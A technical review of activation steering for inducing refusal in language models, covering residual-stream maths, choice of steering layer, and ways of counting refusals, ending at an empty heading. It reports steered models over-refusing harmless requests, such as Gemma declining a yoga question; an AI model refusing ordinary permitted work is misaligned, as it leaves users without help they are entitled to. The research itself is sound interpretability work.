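# Choosing the Layer at Which Activation Steering Induces Refusal in Language Models

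## The residual stream, steering vectors and refusal

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by adding a list of numbers to those the model computes internally as it processes text. Researchers have used it to change the mood and topic of a model's output and how readily the model flatters users. They have also used it to make models refuse requests. A model computes its internal numbers in a few dozen successive stages, called layers, and the result of steering towards refusal depends heavily on the layer at which the new numbers are added.

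### How a transformer produces text

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Almost all current language models are transformers, which first replace each token with a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. In Llama 2 7B Chat, a Meta model used in many steering experiments, each vector has 4,096 numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, 32 in this model, each with two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, so that the vector for "it" can pick up something from the noun that "it" stands for. The feed-forward part, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each token's vector separately.

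Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes an output of the same length and adds it on. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write this as two additions, where $x_i^{(l)}$ is the vector for token number $i$ as it enters layer $l$:

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big)$$

$$x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

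The first line adds the attention output, which depends on token $i$ and the tokens before it (hence the subscript $1{:}i$). The second line adds the MLP output and gives the vector that enters the next layer. Both lines omit some details, including a rescaling step called layer normalisation.

The residual stream is the running vector that each token carries through the model's layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added, and later layers take their input from that sum. Since attention and MLP outputs are both added to the stream, many researchers expect a model's factual knowledge and its habits of behaviour to combine there.

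After the last layer, the model converts the final vector of the last token into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities. It picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The model generates a refusal like any other reply, one token at a time.

An activation is the value that one of these internal vectors takes for a particular input. In work on steering, it is usually the residual stream after a given layer. Arditi and colleagues instead record the stream as it enters the layer they name, while Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, records it as it leaves. Two papers can therefore give the same activation layer numbers that differ by one.

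### Making a steering vector and adding it

The usual recipe starts with two sets of prompts, one that the model refuses and one that it answers. The researcher runs the model on every prompt, records the activation at one layer and one token position (often the last token of the prompt), and averages the activations within each set. Subtracting one average from the other gives the steering vector:

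$$v^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{p \in R} h^{(l)}(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{q \in A} h^{(l)}(q)$$

Here $R$ is the set of refused prompts, $A$ the set of answered ones, and $h^{(l)}(p)$ the activation at layer $l$ for prompt $p$. This is the difference in means. Averaging washes out most of what is peculiar to a single prompt, and subtracting removes what the two sets share. With luck, what remains is whatever separates refusing from answering. Steering then consists of one more addition:

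$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ is the steering strength. The model continues its computation from $h'$. For a given text, the computation in the layers below the intervention is unchanged, and all the layers above it work from the altered stream.

A residual stream of only three numbers is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that the average activation over refused prompts is (2, 0, 1) and the average over answered prompts is (0, 1, 1). The steering vector is then

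$$v = (2, 0, 1) - (0, 1, 1) = (2, -1, 0).$$

The third number is the same in both averages, so the vector leaves it alone. Now a new prompt arrives, and its activation is (0.2, 0.8, 1.1), close to the answered average. Adding the vector at strength 1 gives

$$h' = (0.2, 0.8, 1.1) + (2, -1, 0) = (2.2, -0.2, 1.1).$$

The activation is now 0.3 from the refused average, the same distance it was from the answered average before steering. It has kept the small deviations that made this prompt different from the others. At strength 0.5, it would have moved about halfway, to (1.2, 0.3, 1.1). At strength 10, it would have moved to (20.2, −9.2, 1.1), far from both averages, and the later layers would have received an input unlike either set.

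Arditi and colleagues computed steering vectors from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and tested them on 13 open chat models. Adding the vector at a single layer made the models refuse ordinary requests they would otherwise have answered. For example, Google's Gemma 7B normally answers a question about the physical benefits of yoga with a list, but after steering it refused on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous without proper guidance.

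A researcher can also make steering permanent by retraining some of the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) so that the layer's own output includes the shift and the vector no longer has to be added on each run. Guang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASRU*, do this by updating a single matrix in the MLP of one layer.

### History

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, made steering vectors from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". They also searched for the best layer, and found that a vector for the topic of weddings worked best at layer 6 of GPT-2-XL, an older model. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise, and included refusal among seven behaviours. Later papers mostly cite the conference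 version, Rimsky and colleagues (2024), which lists the same first author under a different surname.

### Four choices

The formula is short, but it leaves four things open: the prompts behind the vector, the layer, the strength and the token positions.

What a steering vector represents depends on the prompts used to compute it. Arditi and colleagues contrast harmful instructions with harmless ones, so their two sets differ in subject matter as well as in whether the model refuses, and the vector may capture some of both. Panickssery and colleagues hold the subject fixed by giving the model the same multiple-choice question twice, followed once by the letter of the refusing answer and once by the letter of the other, and taking the difference in activations at that letter. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (Ali, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses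 the same format. In its sample item, a user wants help stealing money, and the two options are to decline or to offer tips. This format cancels out the topic, but the vector then comes from an artificial situation in which the model picks a letter, and a shift measured there may not carry over fully to free text.

The researcher chooses a layer at which to measure the vector and a layer at which to add it. These are normally the same, though the formula allows them to differ.

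Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) note in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that with too little strength the behaviour does not appear, and with too much the model's performance degrades beyond repair. They analysed a simplified model mathematically and found that, as strength grows, the probability of most tokens rises, peaks and then falls, while the few tokens most strongly tied to the target keep gaining probability. At high enough strength, the simplified model puts nearly all its probability on those few tokens, which suggests why an oversteered model might repeat itself or babble. In practice, Panickssery and colleagues found that large multipliers made Llama 2's text worse, as judged by both human readers and an AI grader.

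A strength of 1 can also be a large or small change, depending on the layer and the model. Raj points out that the typical size of the residual stream varies with both, and so reports the added vector's length as a fraction of the stream's typical length at that layer. In the three-number example, the vector is about 1.6 times as long as the activation it is added to, which is a very large change. If the activations at another layer were ten times as long, the same vector would be only 16% of their length.

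Methods differ most in the token positions at which they add the vector. Arditi and colleagues add it at every position, whereas Panickssery and colleagues add it only after the end of the user's prompt. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) argues for varying the strength from token to token, because an instruction in a prompt can shift the activations strongly at some positions and hardly at all at others. Adding the vector at a constant strength does not reproduce this pattern.

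### Two kinds of refusal

Models refuse some requests because they classify them as harmful (safety refusals) and others because they lack the information, or are meant to lack it (knowledge refusals).

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, wrote 213 sets of matched questions to compare the two kinds of refusal. In one set, a user who asks for the phone number of a character in a novel should get a knowledge refusal, since no such number exists. A nearly identical question about a named woman in the same apartment building should get a safety refusal, since her number is private. Each question also has a harmless counterpart that the model should answer, about the Library of Congress in the first case and the building's management office in the second.

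The researchers derived one vector from each contrast and added each one while the model read the harmless questions. Either vector generally made refusals more frequent. The increase was large in a model based on Llama 3, moderate in one based on Qwen2.5 and small in one based on Gemma 2. So the two kinds of refusal have something in common inside the model, and a method that works well on one model may have little effect on another.

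The phrase "meant to lack" covers a case that falls between the two. Guang and colleagues work on unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer gives out chosen information. Given a photograph of a person, their models can reveal private details learned in training. The motive for preventing this is privacy, which resembles a safety motive, but the reply they want is the one a model would give if it had never learned the details, such as that the answer cannot be inferred from the image. They therefore build their vector from a contrast in knowledge, subtracting the average activation for the faces to be forgotten from the average for synthetic faces the model has never seen. In this literature, such a reply counts as a knowledge refusal.

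### Why anyone would induce refusal

The most obvious use of steering towards refusal is to block harmful requests that a model still answers after training. Taimeskhanov and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about running a harmful command on a computer. A vector built from safe and malicious prompts moves the model towards the cautious reply. Steering is also appealing because it takes little compute to make a vector. Panickssery and colleagues made one in less than five minutes on one graphics processor.

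A second use of refusal is unlearning. Companies cannot realistically retrain a large model from scratch each time they have to remove someone's details, and teaching the model to decline questions about those details costs less. Teaching refusal also tends to give better replies than methods that simply penalise the correct answer. Guang and colleagues found that those methods often left the model inventing false details or producing garbled text.

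Other researchers induce refusal in order to understand it. When a model refuses a harmless request, such as one about yoga, only after a steering vector is added, the vector must have caused the refusal, because the request is the same. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) starts from steered refusals of this sort and traces which parts of the model carry the effect forward.

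The yoga example also shows the main hazard, which is over-refusal. A vector strong enough to make a model refuse harmful requests may make it refuse harmless ones too. After Guang and colleagues applied steering, their model began to refuse questions it should still have answered, so they added a second stage of training to correct this.

### One vector for every layer

The recipe for a steering vector does not specify a layer. In a model with 32 layers, it yields 32 different vectors, and researchers can add each one at the layer it came from. Ali and colleagues did this with Llama 2 models of three sizes. The best layer also varies between models. In three small models from different developers, Cheng and colleagues got their best refusal vectors at layers 15, 12 and 20, each at a different token position. Raj warns that both the intended effect and the damage to other abilities can vary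 sharply with layer and steering strength. The same procedure can therefore have no effect at one layer, produce a clean refusal at another, and make the model output nonsense at a third.

Researchers often try several layers and keep the one that yields the most refusals. Guang and colleagues chose their layer this way from a few in the middle of the model. Raj also chose the layer by the size of the behavioural shift, and measured harm to general abilities only afterwards. That order leaves open whether a neighbouring layer would have given nearly the same shift with less harm. The layer with the most refusals may not be the best one to use, and researchers may not have to try every layer to find a good one.

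## The theoretical case for intervening in the residual stream

Researchers who search for the best layer have usually already decided to add the vector to the residual stream. Guang and colleagues justify this choice in an appendix, writing that prior work suggests "factual and behavioral knowledge is usually integrated in the residual stream". They conclude from this that they should choose the layer with the highest probability of refusal.

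If "integrated" means only that the residual stream sums the attention and MLP outputs, the claim is true by construction at every layer. It is then a reason to intervene on the stream, but not to prefer one layer over another. The claim would help with choosing a layer only if it meant that the model combines stored knowledge with response tendencies at a particular depth and determines its reply there. Only experiments can show whether this happens, and the answer may differ between behaviours.

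### The papers behind the claim

Guang and colleagues cite two papers, neither of them about refusal: Turner and colleagues' study of activation engineering, and *Mitigating Language Confusion Through Inference-Time Intervention* by Yunfan, Zou and colleagues (2025).

Turner and colleagues steered topic, sentiment and toxicity by adding vectors to the residual stream, which shows that an added vector can change the output, at least for the prompts they tried. They tested factual recall only to check for side effects. They gave GPT-2-XL nearly 30,000 fact-completion prompts, with and without a vector for weddings, and the correct answer was among the model's top guesses about equally often. A topic vector can therefore be added without disturbing factual recall, but this does not show where a model combines facts with behaviour.

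The paper also states, citing earlier work, that middle layers work best. Yet the wedding vector, which worked best at layer 6 of GPT-2-XL's 48 layers, already worked at the first. Perhaps the model needs little processing to represent a topic, since single words like "bride" indicate it.

Yunfan and colleagues steer models that reply in the wrong language, a fault known as language confusion. Their view of the stream draws on *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022), which treats a token's vector as a changing distribution over the next word. Each MLP output updates that distribution, and the update breaks down into smaller ones that often promote a recognisable concept. This is good evidence for the weaker claim, that the stream accumulates content. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of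 Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) bears on the stronger claim because it traces language confusion to failures in the final layers. If that is right, the choice of language can go wrong very late, and there is no reason to expect refusal to be decided at the same layers.

### One shared sum

The better argument for the stream comes from the architecture. Take one token in a model with $L$ layers, and let $a^{(k)}$ and $m^{(k)}$ be the attention and MLP outputs of layer $k$. The vector that leaves the last layer is

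$$x^{(L+1)} = x^{(1)} + \sum_{k=1}^{l-1}\big(a^{(k)} + m^{(k)}\big) + \sum_{k=l}^{L}\big(a^{(k)} + m^{(k)}\big)$$

where $x^{(1)}$ is the original token vector and $l$ is any layer at which someone might intervene. The first two terms make up the stream as it enters layer $l$, and the last sum is what the remaining layers will add. A steering vector added at layer $l$ therefore acts in two ways. It becomes part of the total directly, and it changes the input of every later layer, which changes what those layers add.

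How much a later layer responds to a steering vector depends on the vector's direction. Elhage and colleagues point out that each layer takes its input from the stream through a linear projection, so it can respond to some directions and not others. *Talking Heads* (2024) found that earlier layers in two language models placed features in small subspaces of the stream, and later layers read from those subspaces.

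Content stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads (the parallel units within an attention layer) do this by adding the negative of the content they read. They could remove a steering vector in the same way, so a vector that reaches the later layers may not last to the end. The detailed analysis by Elhage and colleagues covered models with at most two layers and no MLPs. Large models have the same additive structure, but that analysis does not establish how they use it.

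Factual recall gives a further reason to prefer the residual stream, because it seems to need both attention and MLPs. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) summarises two earlier studies of recall. Meng and colleagues (2022) traced facts to MLPs in the middle layers of GPT-2. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) found that early MLPs add related attributes to the vector of the subject, such as "iPhone", and that late attention moves the right attribute to the last token, where the model predicts the next word. An intervention on the MLPs alone or on attention alone would miss part of this process, whereas the stream receives the output of both.

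Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, add that no information can bypass a change to the whole residual stream. If a researcher changes only the attention or MLP output, the rest of the stream can still carry the old information forward. The claim holds only if the researcher changes the stream at every token, as Marshall and colleagues do, because later attention can otherwise bring in information from the unchanged tokens. A bypass matters more for their method than for plain addition, which leaves the original content in place anyway. Their method sets the activation's position along the refusal direction to a fixed value, whatever it was before, and a bypass could let the old value still affect later layers.

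Some direct evidence supports steering the residual stream rather than a single component to induce refusal. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained models to refuse harmful requests and then steered them further towards refusal through either the stream or one attention head. In a version of Gemma 2 9B, steering one head barely reduced the number of harmful answers. The researchers suggest that the other heads, which had similar effects on refusal, compensated. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering one head produced endless loops and repeated questions.

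Steering the residual stream worked in Gemma and left the model's exam scores roughly unchanged. The results were worse in Llama, where one version's accuracy on a sample of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 35.5% to 16.5% at strength 5 and to zero at strength 10. A vector that reaches every later layer also affects whatever else those layers compute. Elhage and colleagues note that halfway up a 50-layer model, the layers below have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. With so many neurons sharing the stream, a steering vector may well overlap with unrelated content.

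### When facts and instructions enter the stream

The stronger claim, that knowledge and behaviour come together at a particular depth, calls for experiments that follow content from layer to layer.

Ortu and colleagues used prompts that set a fact against a false statement, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They ran 10,000 of these through GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, which followed the false statement 96% of the time. They then applied the model's final conversion into word scores to the stream at intermediate layers. At the subject token in the second sentence, the average score of the true answer, "Apple", rose from 0.9 to 1.93 after the first MLP. At the last token, the two answers scored almost the same in the first five layers, after which "Google" pulled ahead, mostly through attention. So the model had the fact at the subject token several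 layers before it settled the conflict at the last token. The method can mislead in early layers, where the stream may not yet be in a form that suits the final conversion, so "Google" may have started to pull ahead earlier than these scores suggest.

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) studied something closer to a behavioural choice in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*. Their prompts state a falsehood, such as that the capital of France is London, and then tell the model either to ignore it or to rely on it. When asked for the capital of France, the model should answer Paris if told to ignore the falsehood and London if told to rely on it. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, until it did this well, and then used activation patching, which means running the model on two prompts, copying some activations from one run into the other, and checking whether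 the answer changes.

Copying the attention outputs of layers 12 to 16 at the last token was enough to switch the answer in either direction. When the researchers switched the model towards the stated falsehood, "London" had a low probability until after layer 24. They could not effectively transfer either kind of answer without patching layer 24. The instruction therefore seems to enter the last token's stream by about layer 16, and later layers seem to use it to retrieve one answer or the other.

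Minder and colleagues then looked for a single direction at layer 16 that encoded the choice. They deleted the written instruction from the prompts and set the position along this direction by hand. The model gave the right answer under both settings for 83% of the questions, compared with 95% when it had the written instruction. The same direction worked in the original chat model, before fine-tuning, where the figure was 73%. They found similar directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

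This is the best support here for the stronger claim, because a choice about how to respond becomes available in the residual stream at an identifiable layer. However, the facts become available at a different layer, and the choice is between two answers, which is different from refusing to answer.

### The argument for middle layers

The usual argument for steering at middle layers is that early layers have not yet formed the abstract content the vector should capture, while late layers leave too little computation to act on it. Both claims follow from the sum above, because as $l$ rises, more layers have added to the stream and fewer remain to respond.

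Chat models wrap every prompt in the same template, so the last token before the reply is the same whether the user asks for a bomb recipe or a cake recipe. In models such as Llama, that token's vector before the first layer is also the same. Its average over refused prompts therefore equals its average over answered ones, and the steering vector, which is the difference between them, is zero. The two averages can differ only after attention has brought in information from the request. The first layers may pick up individual words such as "bomb", but judging that a request is harmful often means combining several words, which takes more layers.

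At the other end, suppose that the vector goes in after the last layer. Leaving out the final normalisation, the model multiplies the stream by a matrix $W_U$ to get its word scores:

$$W_U(x + \alpha v) = W_U x + \alpha W_U v$$

The term $\alpha W_U v$ added to the logits is the same for every prompt and at every position in the reply. If it favours "Sorry", it does so as much at the fiftieth word as at the first. This might still start a refusal, because the model continues from its own first words, but it also makes repetition more likely. Adding the vector at an earlier layer lets the remaining layers respond to it differently in different contexts.

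Geva and colleagues saved 20% of computation on average with a simple rule for stopping before the last layer. If a prediction is often settled before the end, the final layers have less influence over it.

Even so, the argument rules out the earliest and latest layers but leaves a wide band between them. It does not establish where the middle of a 32-layer model starts, or whether layer 14 should work better than layer 18. Marshall and colleagues intervened near the midpoint, but they picked the exact layer by inspecting outputs. Different behaviours also need different amounts of processing, as the wedding vector illustrates.

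The reasoning also has a gap, because the case against early layers is mostly about where to measure the vector, while the case against late layers is about where to add it. A researcher could measure the vector at layer 16 and add it at layer 8. The general argument doesn't establish whether the vector would then survive until the later layers can use it, or whether the layers in between would distort or remove it.

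### Does finding a behaviour show where to change it?

If theory gives only a band of layers, finding where the model carries the relevant content may not show where in that band to intervene. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach on facts and found that knowing where a model stores a fact did not help in choosing which layer to edit.

They located facts with causal tracing, a form of patching that Meng and colleagues developed. One of their examples is the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", for which GPT-J, a 28-layer model, gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the words "The Space Needle" cuts this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations at one place and measures how much of the lost probability comes back:

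$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

If restoring some activations brought "Seattle" back to 0.5, the effect would be about 0.54. A large effect suggests that those activations carry the fact. Hase and colleagues computed this effect for the MLP outputs, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time.

Researchers measured tracing effects by layer for 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They also rewrote each fact by editing the weights of one MLP, and repeated the edit at nine layers. If facts were easiest to change where the model carries them, edits should have worked better at layers with large tracing effects. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative at layer 6, at −0.13, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and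 adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Most of the variation behind those percentages probably comes from the difference between the last layer and the others, which left little for tracing to explain. Edits achieved on average 99% of the maximum possible improvement at layer 6, and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Still, the results show that researchers could change a fact at almost any layer, including layers where tracing found little sign of it. The shared sum would lead us to expect this, since a change at any layer but the last still passes through later layers.

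The best defence of localisation is that Hase and colleagues tested something quite different from steering. They overwrote single facts in a model's weights, while steering shifts a general tendency in its activations. For steering, where a fact is stored may matter less than where the model uses a decision. They also found that the relationship between tracing results and editing success partly returned when the edit resembled the tracing procedure, with a noised prompt and the true answer as the target. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results. Minder and colleagues used patching to choose layer 16 and found a direction there that worked. But they searched only at that layer, so their result shows that patching can lead to a usable layer, not that it finds the best one.

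Nguyen and colleagues come closest to a direct test for refusal. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B, they steered at the five layers where patching the stream had the largest effect on refusal, and separately at the five where the refusal vector was longest relative to the stream. They measured the share of adversarial harmful prompts that still got a harmful answer. In a Gemma 2 9B model trained on safety reasoning, steering where the vector was longest (layers 22 to 26) cut this share by 18.8 percentage points, while steering where patching had the largest effect (layers between 27 and 40) cut it by 5.8. In a version of Qwen3 8B, the reductions were 28.2 and 10.8 points. Gemma's exam scores held steady, but steering Qwen where the vector was longest ruined its scores. This makes the Qwen result harder to interpret, because an incoherent model gives few harmful answers even if it doesn't refuse.

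The likely explanation is that the stream already holds a nearly finished answer near the end of the model, so patching the whole stream copies that answer from one run to another. This has a large effect even though few layers remain to respond to an added vector. Minder and colleagues patched attention outputs instead, which shows when information arrives. That seems more useful for choosing a steering layer, though none of these studies compared the two kinds of patching on refusal.

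### If facts and refusal sit at different depths

The patching results suggest that factual and behavioural knowledge can lie in different layers, which would matter a great deal for unlearning. Guang and colleagues discuss the two together, as if one layer could serve for both.

Suppose a model is given a photograph of a person, retrieves their occupation at layer 12, and determines at layer 20 whether to answer. A vector added at layer 20 could make the model refuse, but the occupation would already be in the residual stream, and a differently worded question might still elicit it. A vector added at layer 10 might prevent the retrieval, but if it does not also cause a refusal in later layers, the model may invent an occupation.

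The order could also be reversed, as in Minder and colleagues' experiments, where the choice appeared by layer 16 and the answers around layer 24. A vector added at layer 16 might then produce the refusal before the private detail reached the last token. The detail could still be present at other tokens, as "Apple" was at the word "iPhone" in GPT-2. In both cases, a search for the layer with the most refusals would tend to find the layer where refusal is determined, and counting refusals would not show whether the private detail was still present.

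## How refusals are counted

A layer sweep compares candidate layers by how often the steered model refuses, so miscounting refusals can lead researchers to choose the wrong layer. Researchers mostly count refusals in one of three ways. They search each reply for stock phrases, estimate the chance of refusal from the first token alone, or have a second model classify the reply.

### Matching stock phrases

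Chat models tend to refuse in a few set phrases. Arditi and colleagues list 12 of them, including "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "I cannot", and count a reply as a refusal if any of them appears anywhere in it. The refusal rate is the share of replies counted as refusals.

Searching the replies takes almost no compute, but the model has to generate them first. With 32 candidate layers, 32 prompts and replies of up to 512 tokens (the limit that Arditi and colleagues set), one sweep can require generating more than 500,000 tokens.

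Phrase matching produces false positives because refusal phrases also appear in ordinary replies. A letter of apology, for example, will probably contain "I'm sorry". A model may also decline in its first sentence and then answer anyway, and phrase matching still counts the reply as a refusal.

This error was 15 percentage points in a 2026 replication of the experiment by Arditi and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The replication used 100 harmless prompts from Alpaca, a public set of instructions, and a looser phrase list that included single words such as "cannot". Before steering, the list flagged 15 of the 100 replies, but the replication's author read the replies and found no real refusals. Some prompts referred to missing text, such as a news article to categorise, and the model replied that it couldn't help and asked for the text. After steering, the model refused 99 of the 100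 prompts. The phrase list therefore gave an increase of 84 percentage points instead of the actual 99.

Phrase lists also miss refusals. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) checked keyword matching against human labels. It found that 93% of the replies flagged by keyword matching were refusals, but that the method caught only 56.4% of all refusals. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the keyword classifier in its steering experiments caught a similar share, 57.5%, and tended to miss softer refusals.

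Knowledge refusals are especially easy to miss. A reply such as "The answer cannot be inferred from the image", the kind that Guang and colleagues want after unlearning, contains none of the 12 phrases. LUNAR, another unlearning method, instead measures how similar a reply is to a reference refusal.

A phrase list can misrank the layers if it misses a larger share of refusals at some layers than at others. Missing the same share at every layer would not change the ranking. Suppose the model refuses 60% of prompts at layer 12, always in stock phrases, and 80% at layer 16, always in softer words. A list that catches 95% of stock refusals and 57.5% of soft ones would detect refusals on 57% of prompts at layer 12 and 46% at layer 16, so the researcher would wrongly choose layer 12.

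Steering can change the style of a refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, built 11 steering vectors from different kinds of refused prompts. One vector made models stress that they were not human, while another produced terse expressions of confusion. The researchers varied the prompts rather than the layer, but vectors from different layers may well produce different styles too.

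### The refusal score

The refusal score takes much less compute, because the model predicts only one token per prompt. The sweep above would take 1,024 predictions instead of half a million.

The method works because a model's refusals tend to start with the same few tokens. *SDialog* (2025), a toolkit for building and testing dialogue systems, includes a demonstration with Llama 3 8B Instruct. On harmful requests, the model gave "I" an average probability of 0.95 as the first token. On harmless requests, the first token varied more, and the most likely one, "Here", had an average probability of only 0.26.

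Arditi and colleagues choose a set $R$ of refusal tokens for each family of models. For Llama 3 the set contains only "I", as in "I cannot". For Qwen it contains "I" and "As", as in "As an AI". If $p_t$ is the probability that the reply opens with token $t$, then the probability that it opens with a refusal token is

$$P = \sum_{t \in R} p_t$$

The refusal score is the log-odds of this probability:

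$$\text{refusal score} = \log\frac{P}{1-P} = \log\sum_{t \in R} p_t \;-\; \log\sum_{t \notin R} p_t$$

The two forms are equal because all the token probabilities sum to 1, so $1-P$ is the total for the tokens outside $R$. (Arditi and colleagues call this quantity the "refusal metric" and use "refusal score" for the result of a phrase match.)

A score of zero means that a refusal opening is as likely as not. A probability of 0.9 gives a score of 2.2, 0.99 gives 4.6 and 0.9999 gives 9.2. The logarithm spreads out probabilities that would otherwise look almost identical because they are all close to 0 or all close to 1.

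When the refusal rate is zero at several layers, the score still shows at which of them the model comes closest to refusing. *Steering to Say No* (2026), which steers models that take both images and text, uses the score to detect shifts too small to change the refusal rate.

The first token is weak evidence of whether a response is a refusal. A response that starts with "I" may be a refusal, but it may also be "I'd be happy to help". *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) traces ten refusals token by token. In these, "sorry" is the third token, and the word that expresses the refusal, such as "cannot", is the seventh.

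A longer opening doesn't fully solve the problem. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses the log-probability that Llama 3.2 3B Instruct will begin its reply with "I can't", which opens about 88% of the refusals in the paper's 11,000 labelled replies. When a prompt the model refused was paired with one it answered, the log-probability was higher for the refused prompt about 76% of the time, while chance would give 50%.

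Someone also has to compile the list of tokens by hand, as *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) points out, and a poor list causes errors. In the Llama 3.1 replication, the steered model still answered only one prompt, which asked for the first line of a story. The model wrote "As he rummaged through the dusty attic...", yet the refusal score was 8.04, which corresponds to a probability above 0.999, probably because the list included "As" to catch "As an AI".

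### When the score and the rate disagree

Researchers usually average the refusal score over prompts, and the average can rank layers differently from the refusal rate. Suppose that a researcher tests two layers on three prompts and gets these probabilities of a refusal opening:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Mean refusal score | Prompts above one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 0.9999 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 1 of 3 |
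| Layer B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 3 of 3 |

The three scores for layer A are 9.21, −0.85 and −0.85, which average 2.5. All three scores for layer B are 0.41. If the model refuses whenever the probability of refusal is above one half and otherwise answers, its refusal rate is 33% at layer A and 100% at layer B. Layer A still has a much higher mean score because its one near-certain refusal outweighs its two failures.

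The same thing happens if the model samples its first token according to the probabilities. The expected refusal rate is then 53% at layer A and 60% at layer B.

One half is only a rough threshold, though. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so the model can start with "I" at a probability of only 0.3 if the remaining 0.7 is spread across many other openings. The model might then refuse all three prompts at layer A as well.

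The median score and the share of prompts with a positive score would both show the imbalance in this example, and neither requires extra computation. The median is −0.85 for layer A and 0.41 for layer B.

### A second model as judge

A judge model reads the complete reply, usually along with the prompt, and labels it as a refusal or an answer. Some judges are models trained for content moderation, such as WildGuard, which detects safety risks as well as refusals. Others are general chat models given written instructions. This measure takes the most compute, because one model generates the full reply and another reads it, but a judge can recognise a refusal in any wording.

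Several recent studies compare judges with human readers. Joad and colleagues collected replies to the 450 prompts in XSTest, which mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that look similar. Three of the researchers labelled each reply. Quan and colleagues tested a judge from SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark, alongside keyword matching. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the shared verdict of two judges with one human's labels, on a sample chosen to include many difficult replies.

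Simple agreement can flatter a judge, because two readers will sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

| Study | Comparison | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joad and colleagues | WildGuard and human consensus | 96.3% | 0.93 |
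| Joad and colleagues | Phrase matching and human consensus | 90.0% | 0.80 |
| Joad and colleagues | One human and another | 89.7–95.3% | 0.79–0.91 |
| Quan and colleagues | SORRY-Bench judge and humans | – | 0.80 |
| Quan and colleagues | Keyword matching and humans | 77.5% | 0.54 |
| Quan and colleagues | One human and another | – | 0.81 |
| *Door-in-the-Face Requests* | Two agreeing judges and one human | 91.0% | – |

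In both direct comparisons, the judge did better than phrase matching and agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another. But WildGuard's 96.3% agreement covers only the 401 replies that all three people labeled the same way. On all 450 replies, agreement with the majority label was 89.5%.

Most of the replies that are hard to classify neither clearly refuse nor clearly answer. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), two annotators agreed on 95.8% of replies overall but on only 49% of partial refusals. Judges seem to lean towards labelling such replies as refusals. *Door-in-the-Face Requests* reports eight errors by its pair of judges, and in seven of them the judges labelled the reply a refusal when the human had labelled it an answer.

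The false alarms in the Llama 3.1 replication fall in this grey area. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) gives its judge a written rule to label a reply that only asks for missing text as ambiguous, not as a refusal. WildGuard, by contrast, labelled a reply as a refusal when the model asked for more details before recommending a restaurant. A judge without a clear rule might have flagged some of the same 15 replies as refusals.

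Agreement figures are also hard to interpret when nearly every reply is a refusal, as often happens under strong steering. If 99 of 100 replies are refusals, a judge that labels everything a refusal agrees with a human on 99% of them, but its kappa is zero. Kappa can also mislead. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, shows that when one label dominates, a few disagreements can push kappa below zero even though raw agreement is high. It helps to check a judge on a sample with plenty of both refusals and answers, including some replies from the steered model.

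### Text that is neither a refusal nor an answer

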